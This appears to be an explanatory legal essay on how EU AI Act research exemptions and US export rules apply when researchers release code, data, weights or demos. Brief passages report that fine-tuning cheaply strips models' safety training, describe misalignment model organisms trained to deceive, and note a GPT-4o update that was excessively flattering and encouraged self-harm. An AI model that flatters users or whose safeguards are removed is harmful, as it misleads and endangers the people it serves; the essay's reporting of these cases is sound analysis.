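# Where research exemptions end when research artifacts are released

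## Research exemptions and the things researchers release

A research exemption is a rule that frees an activity, person or thing from legal duties because it is part of research. Laws on product safety, export control, copyright, dangerous organisms and, more recently, artificial intelligence contain such rules. They are easiest to apply when the work stays in a laboratory and only a paper leaves it. AI researchers commonly release their code and data along with the paper, and often the trained model, which anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter. Research artifacts are whatever a project produces besides the paper. Depending on the law, an exemption that covers the laboratory work may not cover an artifact once other people have a copy.

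### Why lawmakers exempt research

European lawmakers explained the research exemptions in recital 25 of the EU AI Act, the 2024 law that sets duties for AI according to its risks. They wrote that the Act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research and development (text reproduced by the AI Act Explorer). Recitals are part of an EU law's explanatory preamble and are not binding. The Council of the EU (2025), which represents the member states' governments, also tied the Act's exemptions to freedom of science and room for exploratory work.

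Unfinished work also reaches few people. A credit-scoring model that only its makers can run cannot reject a stranger's loan application. For the same reason, the AI Act's exemption for product-oriented research ends when the system is put on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover real-world trials of high-risk systems, in which the public may encounter the systems earlier.

In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, Wernick and Meding (2026) explain that the maker of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists, document design choices and data practices, and plan for backup and failure. For a university group, much of that work would come after publication, when the doctoral student who wrote the code may have left. Fines reach €35 million for prohibited uses of AI and €15 million for breaches of the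 high-risk rules. Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to target research organisations first. They expect university legal departments to do the damage by advising against publication when the rules are unclear.

A generous exemption invites abuse, however. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might avoid the AI Act, warns that companies could restructure their work to fit the research exemption or the separate open-source software exemption. Even when everyone is honest, it is hard to decide where the research exemption ends, because research units at companies such as Google and Meta do much the same work as academic laboratories.

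### What an exemption can rest on

Lawmakers therefore attach conditions, which come in four main kinds:

- Who does the work. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, a guide to US export rules, describes an exclusion for research at an accredited American institution of higher learning.
- Why they do it. Article 2(6) of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as it stands after the July 2026 amendment, covers AI that people develop and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
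- Where they keep it. Biosafety law has rules for contained use, meaning work with an organism behind barriers that limit its contact with people and the environment.
- Whether they share the results. US export control exempts fundamental research, whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community", in the words of BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of most controls on civilian technology.

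Actual rules mix different kinds of conditions. Oregon State's description includes one about the institution and one about sharing. The BIS definition doesn't specify a type of institution, so a company laboratory can qualify if it publishes freely.

Release affects each kind of condition differently. A university that posts a model online still meets a condition about who did the work. A condition about purpose is harder to apply, because the researcher's aim may be purely scientific while the person who downloads the model has a different one. A condition about place may no longer be met once a copy leaves the building. A condition about sharing differs from the others because release satisfies it.

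### What an AI project produces

Most of the legal difficulty concerns weights. A language model is a very long calculation that predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions fit the examples, and the resulting weights are stored in a file. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, at one byte per weight, running it takes 405 gigabytes of memory and at least eight specialised Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers. Smaller models run on a personal computer. Anyone who has the file and a suitable machine can run the model without anything further from the developer.

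Developers measure training computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Some AI laws use the total to define which models they cover.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. It costs far less than training from scratch, so a university group that could never build a large model can still produce a new version of one, adapted for example to legal drafting or a language with few speakers. The same technique can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly a hundred examples. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also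 weaken the safeguards unintentionally, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

A dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing a model. It may be a few hundred prompts that researchers wrote to trick a chatbot, or it may be as large as the Pile, a public collection of 1,346 gigabytes of text. A demo is a working version of a model, usually on a web page, that visitors can try without installing anything. Under the AI Act, a model becomes an AI system when it is joined to other components, such as a user interface, and Wernick and Meding think a demo can count as one.

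Some research yields artifacts that look alarming out of context. Red-teaming means probing a model for harmful behaviour or weaknesses to report them, and its by-products include collections of working attacks. A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers train to show a harmful tendency, such as deception, so they can study it. The name comes from biology, where laboratories study fruit flies and mice to learn about other animals.

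### The steps of release

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) did much to establish the habit of treating release as a scale rather than a choice between open and closed. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download. Using systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022, Solaiman distinguished six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can audit and study it, and the less control its maker has over what they do with it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version with seven levels, which separates models that customers may fine-tune through an API from those they may only query.

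Those scales mostly describe company products. A research group usually releases a paper alone, code and data, gated weights, open weights, a hosted demo, or some combination of these.

A paper released alone lets readers learn the method and try to reproduce the work from scratch. Hardly anyone can afford to do this for the largest models, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Solaiman still counts a detailed technical paper among the components that help others replicate a model, and warns that people can use such components to cause harm. A journal can retract an article, but readers keep their copies and what they learned.

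Code and data save the recipient much of that labour. Other groups can rerun the experiment, check the reported figures or train a different model on the same examples, provided they have the hardware and the code does not depend on software that only the original laboratory owns. Researchers are under professional pressure to release at least this much. Wernick and Meding point out that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, encourages authors to publish both code and models. Researchers can later remove the files from the site where they posted them, but they cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded.

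Gated access means release only to people who apply, identify themselves or accept conditions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that users on Hugging Face often need only agree to share their username and email address with the model's author, although some authors ask for more information or set terms of use. Anyone who receives the weights can do everything that a holder of open weights can do, whatever the terms permit. The author can refuse new applicants but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Solaiman called gating unreliable for downloadable models, because researchers share things within their own circles and the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor it, but still thought the barrier worth having. Delaying the release of weights can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights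 later, but they leaked after 12 days.

Open weights are weights that anyone may download. Recipients can run the model in private, examine its internal workings, fine-tune it, disable its filters and pass on the altered version. The developer cannot undo any of this. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a motivated person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. After the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times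 a month. A developer can publish a repaired version of an open-weight model but cannot make anyone install it.

A hosted demo gives away the least. The model stays on a server that the researchers own or rent, so visitors can send it requests but cannot inspect or alter the weights. A well-chosen prompt may still draw out harmful output. The host can monitor use, limit the number of requests, block a user or shut the demo down. After a shutdown, only the answers that visitors saved remain in circulation. API access is similar unless it includes fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites Zhan and colleagues, who used a fine-tuning API to remove the protections from a closed model.

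The law does not always weigh most heavily on releases that cannot be withdrawn. A demo is the easiest artifact to withdraw, but the AI Act's high-risk duties can apply to it if it is an AI system for a high-risk use. Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could try to lower their exposure by publishing only the model, for example as bare weights, which cannot be withdrawn once released. They concede that this offers limited legal certainty. It also would not free general-purpose models from the separate duties that apply to them.

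A single model may also pass through several of these steps. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, publishing the weights of the largest 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. If a research model were released this way, an exemption that applied when hosted access opened could have ended by the time the weights were published.

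### Opposite effects of publication

Suppose a university group fine-tunes a language model for an experiment and, when it publishes its paper, uploads the weights to a public website with no conditions attached. Wernick and Meding argue that this upload may count as placing the model on the market under the EU AI Act, in which case the research exemptions no longer cover it. This can apply even if the group charges nothing, because a free download can count as supply.

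Release has the opposite effect under US export control. In the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), *§ 734.7 Published* generally excludes unclassified technology or software from the main export regulations once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it further. Posting it on an open website is one of the listed ways to publish it. If the group instead decides to keep its results restricted or proprietary, BIS treats any technology or software in them that is otherwise within its rules as subject to control again, whether or not a particular export needs a licence. A group that withholds its weights to stay within the European exemption may therefore lose the American one.

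## The two research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's two research exemptions are in Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. Article 2(6) exempts certain systems and models, while Article 2(8) exempts certain activities. Neither mentions universities or any other type of institution, and a project may qualify under one, both or neither.

Article 2(8) is the broader of the two exemptions. It exempts all research, testing and development work on an AI system or model from the Act until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption applies whatever the purpose of the work, so it covers a start-up building a product as well as a doctoral student. The word "solely" does not appear in Article 2(8), although *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) describes it as covering systems developed solely for research and development. Researchers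 must still obey other EU law, such as data protection law, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The Act defines putting into service as supplying a system in the EU for its intended purpose, either to an outside user for first use or for the maker's own use. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a public authority that builds a system to predict benefit fraud and then runs it in-house. By the same logic, a laboratory that starts using its finished tool for sorting microscope images in its own studies has put it into service. Article 2(8) then no longer exempts the tool, and the laboratory has to rely on Article 2(6) for an exemption.

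*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption and Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption. The scientific-use exemption is for finished systems. It covers "AI systems or AI models, including their output", which matters because the Act can otherwise apply to a system outside the EU if people use its output inside the EU. The system or model must be "specifically developed and put into service" solely for science. The University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* tells researchers that both development and use must meet this test. Article 2(6) names no event that ends the exemption, so it presumably lasts as long as science remains the only purpose.

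The Commission's guidelines illustrate both exemptions with manipulation, some forms of which the Act prohibits. Under Article 2(8), developers may experiment before launch with techniques that could be illegal in a consumer app. Under Article 2(6), scientists may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from an AI system.

Recital 25 repeats both exemptions but adds that any other AI system used for research "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation" (AI Act Explorer). A commercial chatbot is therefore not exempt just because a psychologist uses it in an experiment. The recital also treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) infers that product-oriented research can rely only on Article 2(8), and so loses its protection once the result goes into service, even inside the company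 that made it.

### The missing words in Article 2(6)

Article 2(6) refers to systems and models "put into service" for science but does not mention placing them on the market, an important omission for anyone who wants to release them.

Article 2(6) exempts only AI "put into service" for scientific research, and this narrow wording appears deliberate. In the same article's exclusion for military AI, lawmakers listed AI "placed on the market, put into service, or used". On this reading, Article 2(6) does not protect a researcher's act of placing a model on the market, even if the motive is purely scientific.

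Article 2(6) can reasonably be read as an exemption from the rules on market placement too, because it exempts the system or model itself from the whole Act. Meszaros and colleagues seem to read it this way, since they treat a system as exempt if its makers put it into service or place it on the market solely for research. Even on this reading, the exemption may not cover an open release. Pistillo cites Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who argued in 2023, before the Act was final, that a public release probably does not have scientific research as its only purpose.

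Supplying a tool directly to another laboratory is safer. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system to an outside user, so a group that gives a system to colleagues for a joint study can still argue that Article 2(6) covers it, provided the handover is not part of a commercial activity. The argument applies less clearly to model weights supplied alone, because the Act defines "putting into service" only for systems, although Article 2(6) also uses the phrase for models. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) helped start a separate dispute over whether a free upload counts as placing on the market.

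### Separate wording for general-purpose models

The definition of general-purpose AI models, which are models trained at scale that can do a wide range of tasks, has its own research exclusion. Article 3(63) leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the research does not have to be scientific. A large language model that its developer is still testing is therefore not yet a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense, and the duties for such models do not apply to it.

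Recital 97 is narrower, since it refers to models used before market placement for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model should also count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into the developer's own AI system and puts that system into service, even if nobody outside the company has received the model. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

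Recital 109 contains the broadest exemption of these texts, since it would spare people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties of model providers. The "or" seems to cover a model built for commerce and used for science, which Article 2(6) would not. Pistillo rejects that reading because the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital cannot override the articles of a law, and this seems right. Still, a university that releases a general-purpose model for science loses the exclusion in Article 3(63) if the release counts as market placement. Recital 109 would then be among the university's better arguments against having a provider's duties, despite the recital's weak legal force.

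### Testing "sole purpose" on mixed projects

The Act does not explain how to establish a sole purpose. Three kinds of project show where the difficulty lies.

In the first case, a university group and a software company jointly train a model to read lung scans. The university wants to publish, and the company has an option to license the result. Article 2(8) covers both while they are building the model, whatever their motives. The exemption becomes harder to claim once the model is finished and the group begins to use it in further studies. The company's option is evidence of a commercial purpose, and the word "sole" in Article 2(6) excludes any second purpose, however minor. The group would have a much stronger case if the company had donated computing time and taken no rights. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some funders require a company partner even for research with no obvious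 application. On a strict reading, researchers could lose the exemption by meeting the terms of their grant.

A company's own research unit can qualify too. Meszaros and colleagues think that public or private status may be an indication, but that what matters most is whether the activity is exclusively scientific, which public bodies may find easier to show. A company team that trains a small model only to study how such models store facts would have a good claim. The claim is weaker for a general assistant that the company's engineers use to write code for its next product. Pistillo reads "specifically developed" as requiring a model or system made only for science, and most commercial language models are not. On that reading, the Act covers the assistant once the company uses it internally, long before any public release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.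 But Pistillo treats whether the Act applies to internal use as an open question, and a regulator might well hesitate to apply it to tools used only inside the company.

An AI system outside the exemptions has only the duties that attach to its particular use, and these are not always heavy. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, believes the high-risk rules would not govern most uses of AI in medicines research even if neither exemption applied. EFPIA has an interest in that conclusion.

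The third project is a model built for science and later sold. Once the sale places it on the market, Article 2(8) stops applying and science is no longer the sole purpose. Under Recital 25, a system must comply if it reaches the market as a result of exempt research. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether such a model loses its exemption retroactively. The wording of Article 2(8) suggests not, because it exempts activities before the sale, and those activities do not become unlawful afterwards. Compliance may still be difficult in practice, because the researchers may not have kept the records that the high-risk rules require of a seller. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether someone must check a trained model for compliance all the way back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. That is probably too pessimistic for a small model with a known dataset, but fair for one fine-tuned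 from another organisation's weights.

For the reverse case, Meszaros and colleagues imagine developers who start building a melanoma detector for hospitals, then change their minds halfway and finish it purely as a research tool. They call the result unclear because the detector is used for science but was not developed for science throughout. Of a similar case, they say that denying the exemption would be illogical. If a university instead buys a company's finished lung cancer system and uses it only for research, they think the system is clearly not exempt.

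AI researchers often face a version of this problem because many start from a general-purpose model that someone else made. Suppose a group builds a system only to study deception, but builds it around a model that wasn't made for science. Pistillo suggests that the system might qualify separately from the model, because Article 2(6) says "AI systems or AI models", but notes that another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view.

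### Too unclear, or too easy to abuse

Michèle Finck, who holds the chair for law and artificial intelligence at the University of Tübingen, reviewed the exemptions in "In Search of the Lost Research Exemption" (*GRUR International*, October 2025). According to the university's summary, Finck finds them ambiguous and hard to apply, so researchers do not know when the Act covers their work. The exemptions may therefore fail to give research the safe space that legislators intended. Finck asks for clearer guidance on interpreting them.

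The mixed projects above support this, but the uncertainty is not the same for every project. A university that builds a model, studies it in the laboratory and shares only the findings has little reason to worry about either paragraph. The doubts concern partners, reuse and release, which are ordinary parts of AI research. Kostov (2026), in *„Privilegien“ bei der Erforschung maschinellen Lernens*, adds that even exempt researchers may feel pressure to comply, because applying results in practice and letting others reproduce them are so important in machine learning. For example, a company will prefer a research model that already meets the rules for products.

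Liane Colonna of Stockholm University had the opposite worry. *The AI Act’s Research Exemption* (2023), Aalborg University's announcement of a seminar on Colonna's paper, summarises the argument that the proposed Act ignored how modern research crosses disciplines and involves public and private bodies together. Colonna argued that this would invite regulatory arbitrage, with organisations using the exemption to avoid their duties.

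Colonna was writing about a proposal, and the final text gives companies less reason than one might expect to disguise product development as science. Article 2(8) already exempts product development until launch, so the disguise would help only after a system goes into use. The company would then have to show that science was the system's sole purpose, which is a demanding test if regulators apply it strictly. If they accept any project with a research label, Colonna's concern becomes serious, especially for systems that stay in "research" use for years while influencing decisions about real people. A generous reading of "sole purpose" would ease the problem that Finck describes but worsen the one that concerns Colonna.

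Bizzaro and Napolitano blame the confusion on an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research. The exemptions do not quite follow that division, since Article 2(6) depends on purpose and Article 2(8) on timing. Their comparison with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also has special rules for research, is more useful. They argue that the GDPR's safeguards have often become bureaucratic hurdles, particularly for small institutions.

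### The dispute over a definition

The AI Act does not define scientific research. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that no EU law yet defines it in its operative provisions, not even copyright law, which relies on the concept repeatedly. Wyber writes from the perspective of Knowledge Rights 21, a group that represents researchers, universities and libraries.

That may change through the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026. The definition covers research that supports innovation, "such as technological development and demonstration". The work would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical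 standards of its field. A commercial interest would not disqualify it.

Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, are steering the proposal through the European Parliament. Their joint draft report of June 2026 left the Commission's definition largely in place, but they then proposed rival versions. Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development. Kaljurand's removes the sentence on commercial interests and confines research to autonomous work in the public interest. Axel Voss, another member, would define research by its purpose, method and contribution to knowledge, whoever carries it out. Some members would drop the definition altogether because they fear it would weaken data protection.

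Members also disagree about whether building AI is research. Several amendments would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can count as research if it meets the general conditions. Others, from parties on the far left and far right, would exclude developing, training or optimising AI. Wyber sees a tension between such an exclusion and the Commission's campaign to attract AI researchers to Europe. At the end of September 2026, the committees still had to work through the amendments.

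A GDPR definition would not amend the AI Act, but regulators and courts might borrow it. The Commission's version would only partly help company laboratories, because a project with a commercial interest could be scientific research and still fail the AI Act's test if that interest counts as a second purpose. "Technological development and demonstration" also sounds much like the product-oriented work that recital 25 treats separately. Kaljurand's version would make Article 2(6) hard for most companies to use. Oddly, if the definition excluded AI development, a model trained purely to study how models behave might not serve a scientific purpose, while a biologist's protein model still could.

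### The promised guidelines

In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission notes requests for clarity on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices, and undertakes to "make this a priority". However, its list of guidance planned for 2026 does not include the research exemptions, and it gives no date for them. Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026), a Commission news item of January 30, mentions the same requests.

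As of early December 2026, no dedicated guidelines on the two exemptions appear to have been published. The Commission did publish draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on May 19, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The closest thing to an official interpretation of the research exemptions is still the few paragraphs in the guidelines on prohibited practices. Their examples cover experiments and street trials, but not a research group that publishes its model weights.

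The delay matters less for medical researchers, whose questions prompted the Commission's promise, than for groups releasing general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the start of the high-risk rules for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But the first prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, so a group releasing such a model has to interpret the exemptions now.

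## Whether uploading weights places a model on the EU market

Article 2(8) protects research on a model only until someone places the model on the market, and Article 2(6) does not mention market placement at all. Wernick and Meding argued at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that an ordinary academic upload can amount to market placement. ICML's ethics rules require compliance with the AI Act, so researchers who publish there may need to know whether their uploads count as market placement even if no regulator ever contacts them.

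The argument has four premises:

1. Free supply can count as making a model available on the market.
2. Offering weights for download from a public repository is supply.
3. Academic work can be a "commercial activity", which the definition of making available requires.
4. The research exemptions do not cover placing a model on the market.

If all four are true, a university that posts weights can become a provider, with a provider's duties. Wernick and Meding add that the upload could bring a whole project under the Act too early, even if the partners intended to comply at commercial launch.

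Under the Act's definitions, a model can be placed on the EU market even if it is supplied for free. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces these definitions as they stand after the July 2026 amendment. "Making available" means supplying a system or model on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and "placing on the market" means doing so for the first time.

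The premise that uploading weights for download places a model on the EU market is nearly as secure. Recital 97 lists direct download among the ways to place a general-purpose model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give several examples, including a first upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository, access through an API or cloud service, a copy on a customer's own machines, and a chatbot on a website. The developer who uploads the model is the provider, even if another company owns the repository. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, including researchers based outside Europe. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

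Wernick and Meding ask whether uploading is part of research. Using a dictionary definition of research as systematic investigation, they find arguments on both sides. Sharing files helps others continue the work, but the investigation can be complete without it. The answer makes no difference for Article 2(8), because an upload that counts as market placement ends that exemption even if it is also research. For Article 2(6), the answer could support the more generous reading, under which the exemption covers a scientific model however its makers supply it.

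### Whether academic work is commercial

Whether uploading weights places a model on the EU market depends most on whether the upload is part of a commercial activity. If a university releases a model non-commercially, it has not made the model available in the legal sense, however many people download it.

The main objection to this premise comes from the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules. As Wernick and Meding summarise it, a commercial activity means supplying goods in a business-related context. Authorities decide case by case, considering the regularity of the supplies, the type of product, the producer and the supplier's intentions. A non-profit organisation can act commercially in such a context, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count. The Commission asks readers to interpret its examples of market placement in line with the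 Blue Guide. So even under the repository example, an upload must be part of a commercial activity to count as market placement.

A doctoral student who posts one model alongside a thesis resembles the occasional supplier. A publicly funded institute that releases a new version every few months, supports users and seeks industrial partners is much more like a business, even if it never charges anyone. A company's research laboratory would find it hard to deny a business context. Joint projects are the difficult cases, as Finck has pointed out.

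Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial" has a broader meaning in the AI Act than in ordinary product law and includes professional activity. Product law mostly deals with health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, and many high-risk uses are in public administration, so they argue that treating public bodies as non-commercial would defeat the Act's purpose. They also note that the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity by deployers (those who use a system) but not by providers.

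The point about public bodies is weaker than it looks, because the Act also applies to anyone who puts a system into service, and that definition does not require a commercial activity. An authority that builds a system to assess benefit claims and runs it in-house is a provider on either reading. The comparison with deployers can also support the opposite conclusion. Lawmakers wrote "non-professional" for deployers and chose a different word for supply, which suggests they meant something different. If all professional work were commercial, the condition would exclude little besides hobbies.

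The argument from fundamental rights is better, especially for general-purpose models. Their providers' duties depend only on whether the model is placed on the market, since the Act has no separate rule for putting such models into service. If "commercial" is read narrowly, a non-profit laboratory could give away a very capable model and have no duties under the Act. That is a good reason to want a broad reading, but it does not show that the word can be read that way.

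The European Commission's draft guidelines proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP of training computation for general-purpose models, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The final threshold is 10²³ FLOP. In a footnote, the Commission explains that several smaller models on its original reference list were trained only for research, by academic groups and research non-profits, and that it considered them unrepresentative of models that should be within the Act's scope. The footnote does not create an exemption, but it suggests that the Commission was not thinking of universities when it set the threshold.

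A single upload by a university group with no business partner probably does not place the model on the EU market. Wernick and Meding's argument is much stronger for organisations that release models regularly or hope to gain business from them.

### Science, products and open repositories

Wernick and Meding also consider an objection based on freedom of science, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The objection is that the Act's silence about academic publication does not mean that the Act applies to it. They answer that lawmakers protected science through the exemptions, and that the problem is how poorly those exemptions fit AI research. This answer is incomplete because EU courts read legislation in light of the Charter where the wording allows, and "commercial activity" is open to some interpretation. Freedom of science may not be enough by itself to exempt an upload,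 but it supports the narrower reading of "commercial".

Another objection is that the Act is product safety law, which applies to finished products, and that these come from industry and not from research. Wernick and Meding agree that many of the rules are about products, but reply that the Act also deals with effects on people's rights. They add that it may be impossible to say when an AI system is finished, because the Act's definition allows for systems that adapt after deployment. That last point does not help much with weights, since a published file stays the same until someone alters it. But the objection does not help researchers much either, because a research model can be as complete as any product. The question is again whether its makers supplied it commercially.

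Recital 103 of the AI Act provides that making AI components available through open repositories is not, in itself, monetisation. This helps people who want to use the open-source exceptions, which they lose if they monetise a model. It does not prove that an upload is non-commercial, because the Act accepts that free supply can be commercial. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, reports the same rule but credits it to the Commission's guidelines. It also compares the AI Act with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, which excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. inno3 thinks the analysis developed for that law could also apply to the AI Act.

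Wernick and Meding accept that scientific freedom has limits and that uncontrolled access to certain systems is undesirable, which some readers may see as a reason for the Act to cover research releases. But they object that the Act gives researchers duties designed for manufacturers and provides no way to identify which releases are dangerous.

They ask the Commission to state when academic publication triggers the Act, and to give research institutions the privileges small companies have. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, did neither. It left the wording of both research exemptions unchanged and extended several of the privileges to somewhat larger companies, but not to universities.

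### High-risk systems

Even if an upload counts as market placement, the consequences depend on what the researchers released, because the high-risk duties apply to AI systems, not to models by themselves. Suppose a group trains a model to rank job applicants, a use on the Act's high-risk list. If it uploads only the weights, it can argue that it has not released a system. If it also builds a web page where visitors paste in a CV and receive a score, the model and the page together probably form a system.

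The distinction between models and systems is not entirely reliable. The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Some of the high-risk requirements also mention the models inside a system. Wernick and Meding warn that uploading a model to certain repositories could turn it into a system. An obvious example would be a hosting site that adds a window for trying out the model.

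The high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so researchers with a demo online have some time. Systems already on the market or in service when the duties start also get a grace period. According to the amendment's recitals, suppliers can keep offering such a system without new duties as long as its design stays the same, but a significant design change brings in the full requirements. A group that had denied placing its demo on the market might therefore later want to show that it had done so before the duties started.

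### Prohibited practices

The prohibitions in Article 5 restrict researchers more because they cover using a prohibited system as well as placing it on the market or putting it into service. A group that never publishes anything may still break the law if it runs someone else's prohibited system and no exemption applies. Wernick and Meding think the scientific exemption leaves very little room here because lawmakers put health, safety and fundamental rights ahead of innovation when drafting the bans. Their examples of research that could raise the issue include Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of face photographs, and Michal Kosinski's 2021 paper on inferring political orientation from faces.

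The July 2026 amendment added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the recitals, the bans on supply cover systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. A laboratory that releases an image generator for general research could therefore be affected, even if it never intended that use. When users get around the safeguards, the corrections expected of the maker depend partly on how it distributed the system, for example as an open-source release. This seems to be because a maker cannot repair copies already on other people's computers, but it still needs adequate safeguards at the time of release.

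Article 5, like the high-risk rules, refers to systems, so a group that uploads only weights can argue that it has not supplied a system. Relying on that argument would be unwise for a model whose main use is prohibited.

### General-purpose models

Publishing only the weights has no such advantage for general-purpose models, because the duties apply to the model itself, whether people download it or use it through a chatbot. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models placed on the market before August 2, 2025, when the duties began to apply, have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

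The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the ordinary duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build systems on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

Not every language model is general-purpose in this sense. The European Commission uses an indicative test: training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the computation:

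training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 7 billion weights would reach the threshold at about 2.4 trillion tokens. Reaching it depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion weights and falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while another has only 600 million weights but exceeds it because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

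The test has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because it can do just one kind of task. A model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The technology news site The Stack reported, in its coverage of the guidelines, that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be. Few university groups can afford to train such a model alone.

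A research consortium can sometimes place a model on the EU market. Wernick and Meding name BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights built by an international collaboration of researchers, as a possible general-purpose model. When a consortium places a model on the market, the European Commission will usually treat its coordinator as the provider, though sometimes it will treat the consortium itself as the provider. A university that agrees to coordinate such a project may therefore be taking on the legal duties for everyone's work.

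### The open-source exceptions

The Act has separate exceptions for open-source systems and open-source general-purpose models. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices or have transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. In practice the exemption makes very little difference to researchers, because the systems it covers would have almost no duties without it. inno3 calls it purely formal, which is slightly too strong because the Act requires all providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff.

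Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source general-purpose models from the two documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. The European Commission reasons that publishing weights reveals much about a model but little about its training data or how the developer handled copyright. A university may find the summary harder to produce than the policy if different people assembled the data over several years.

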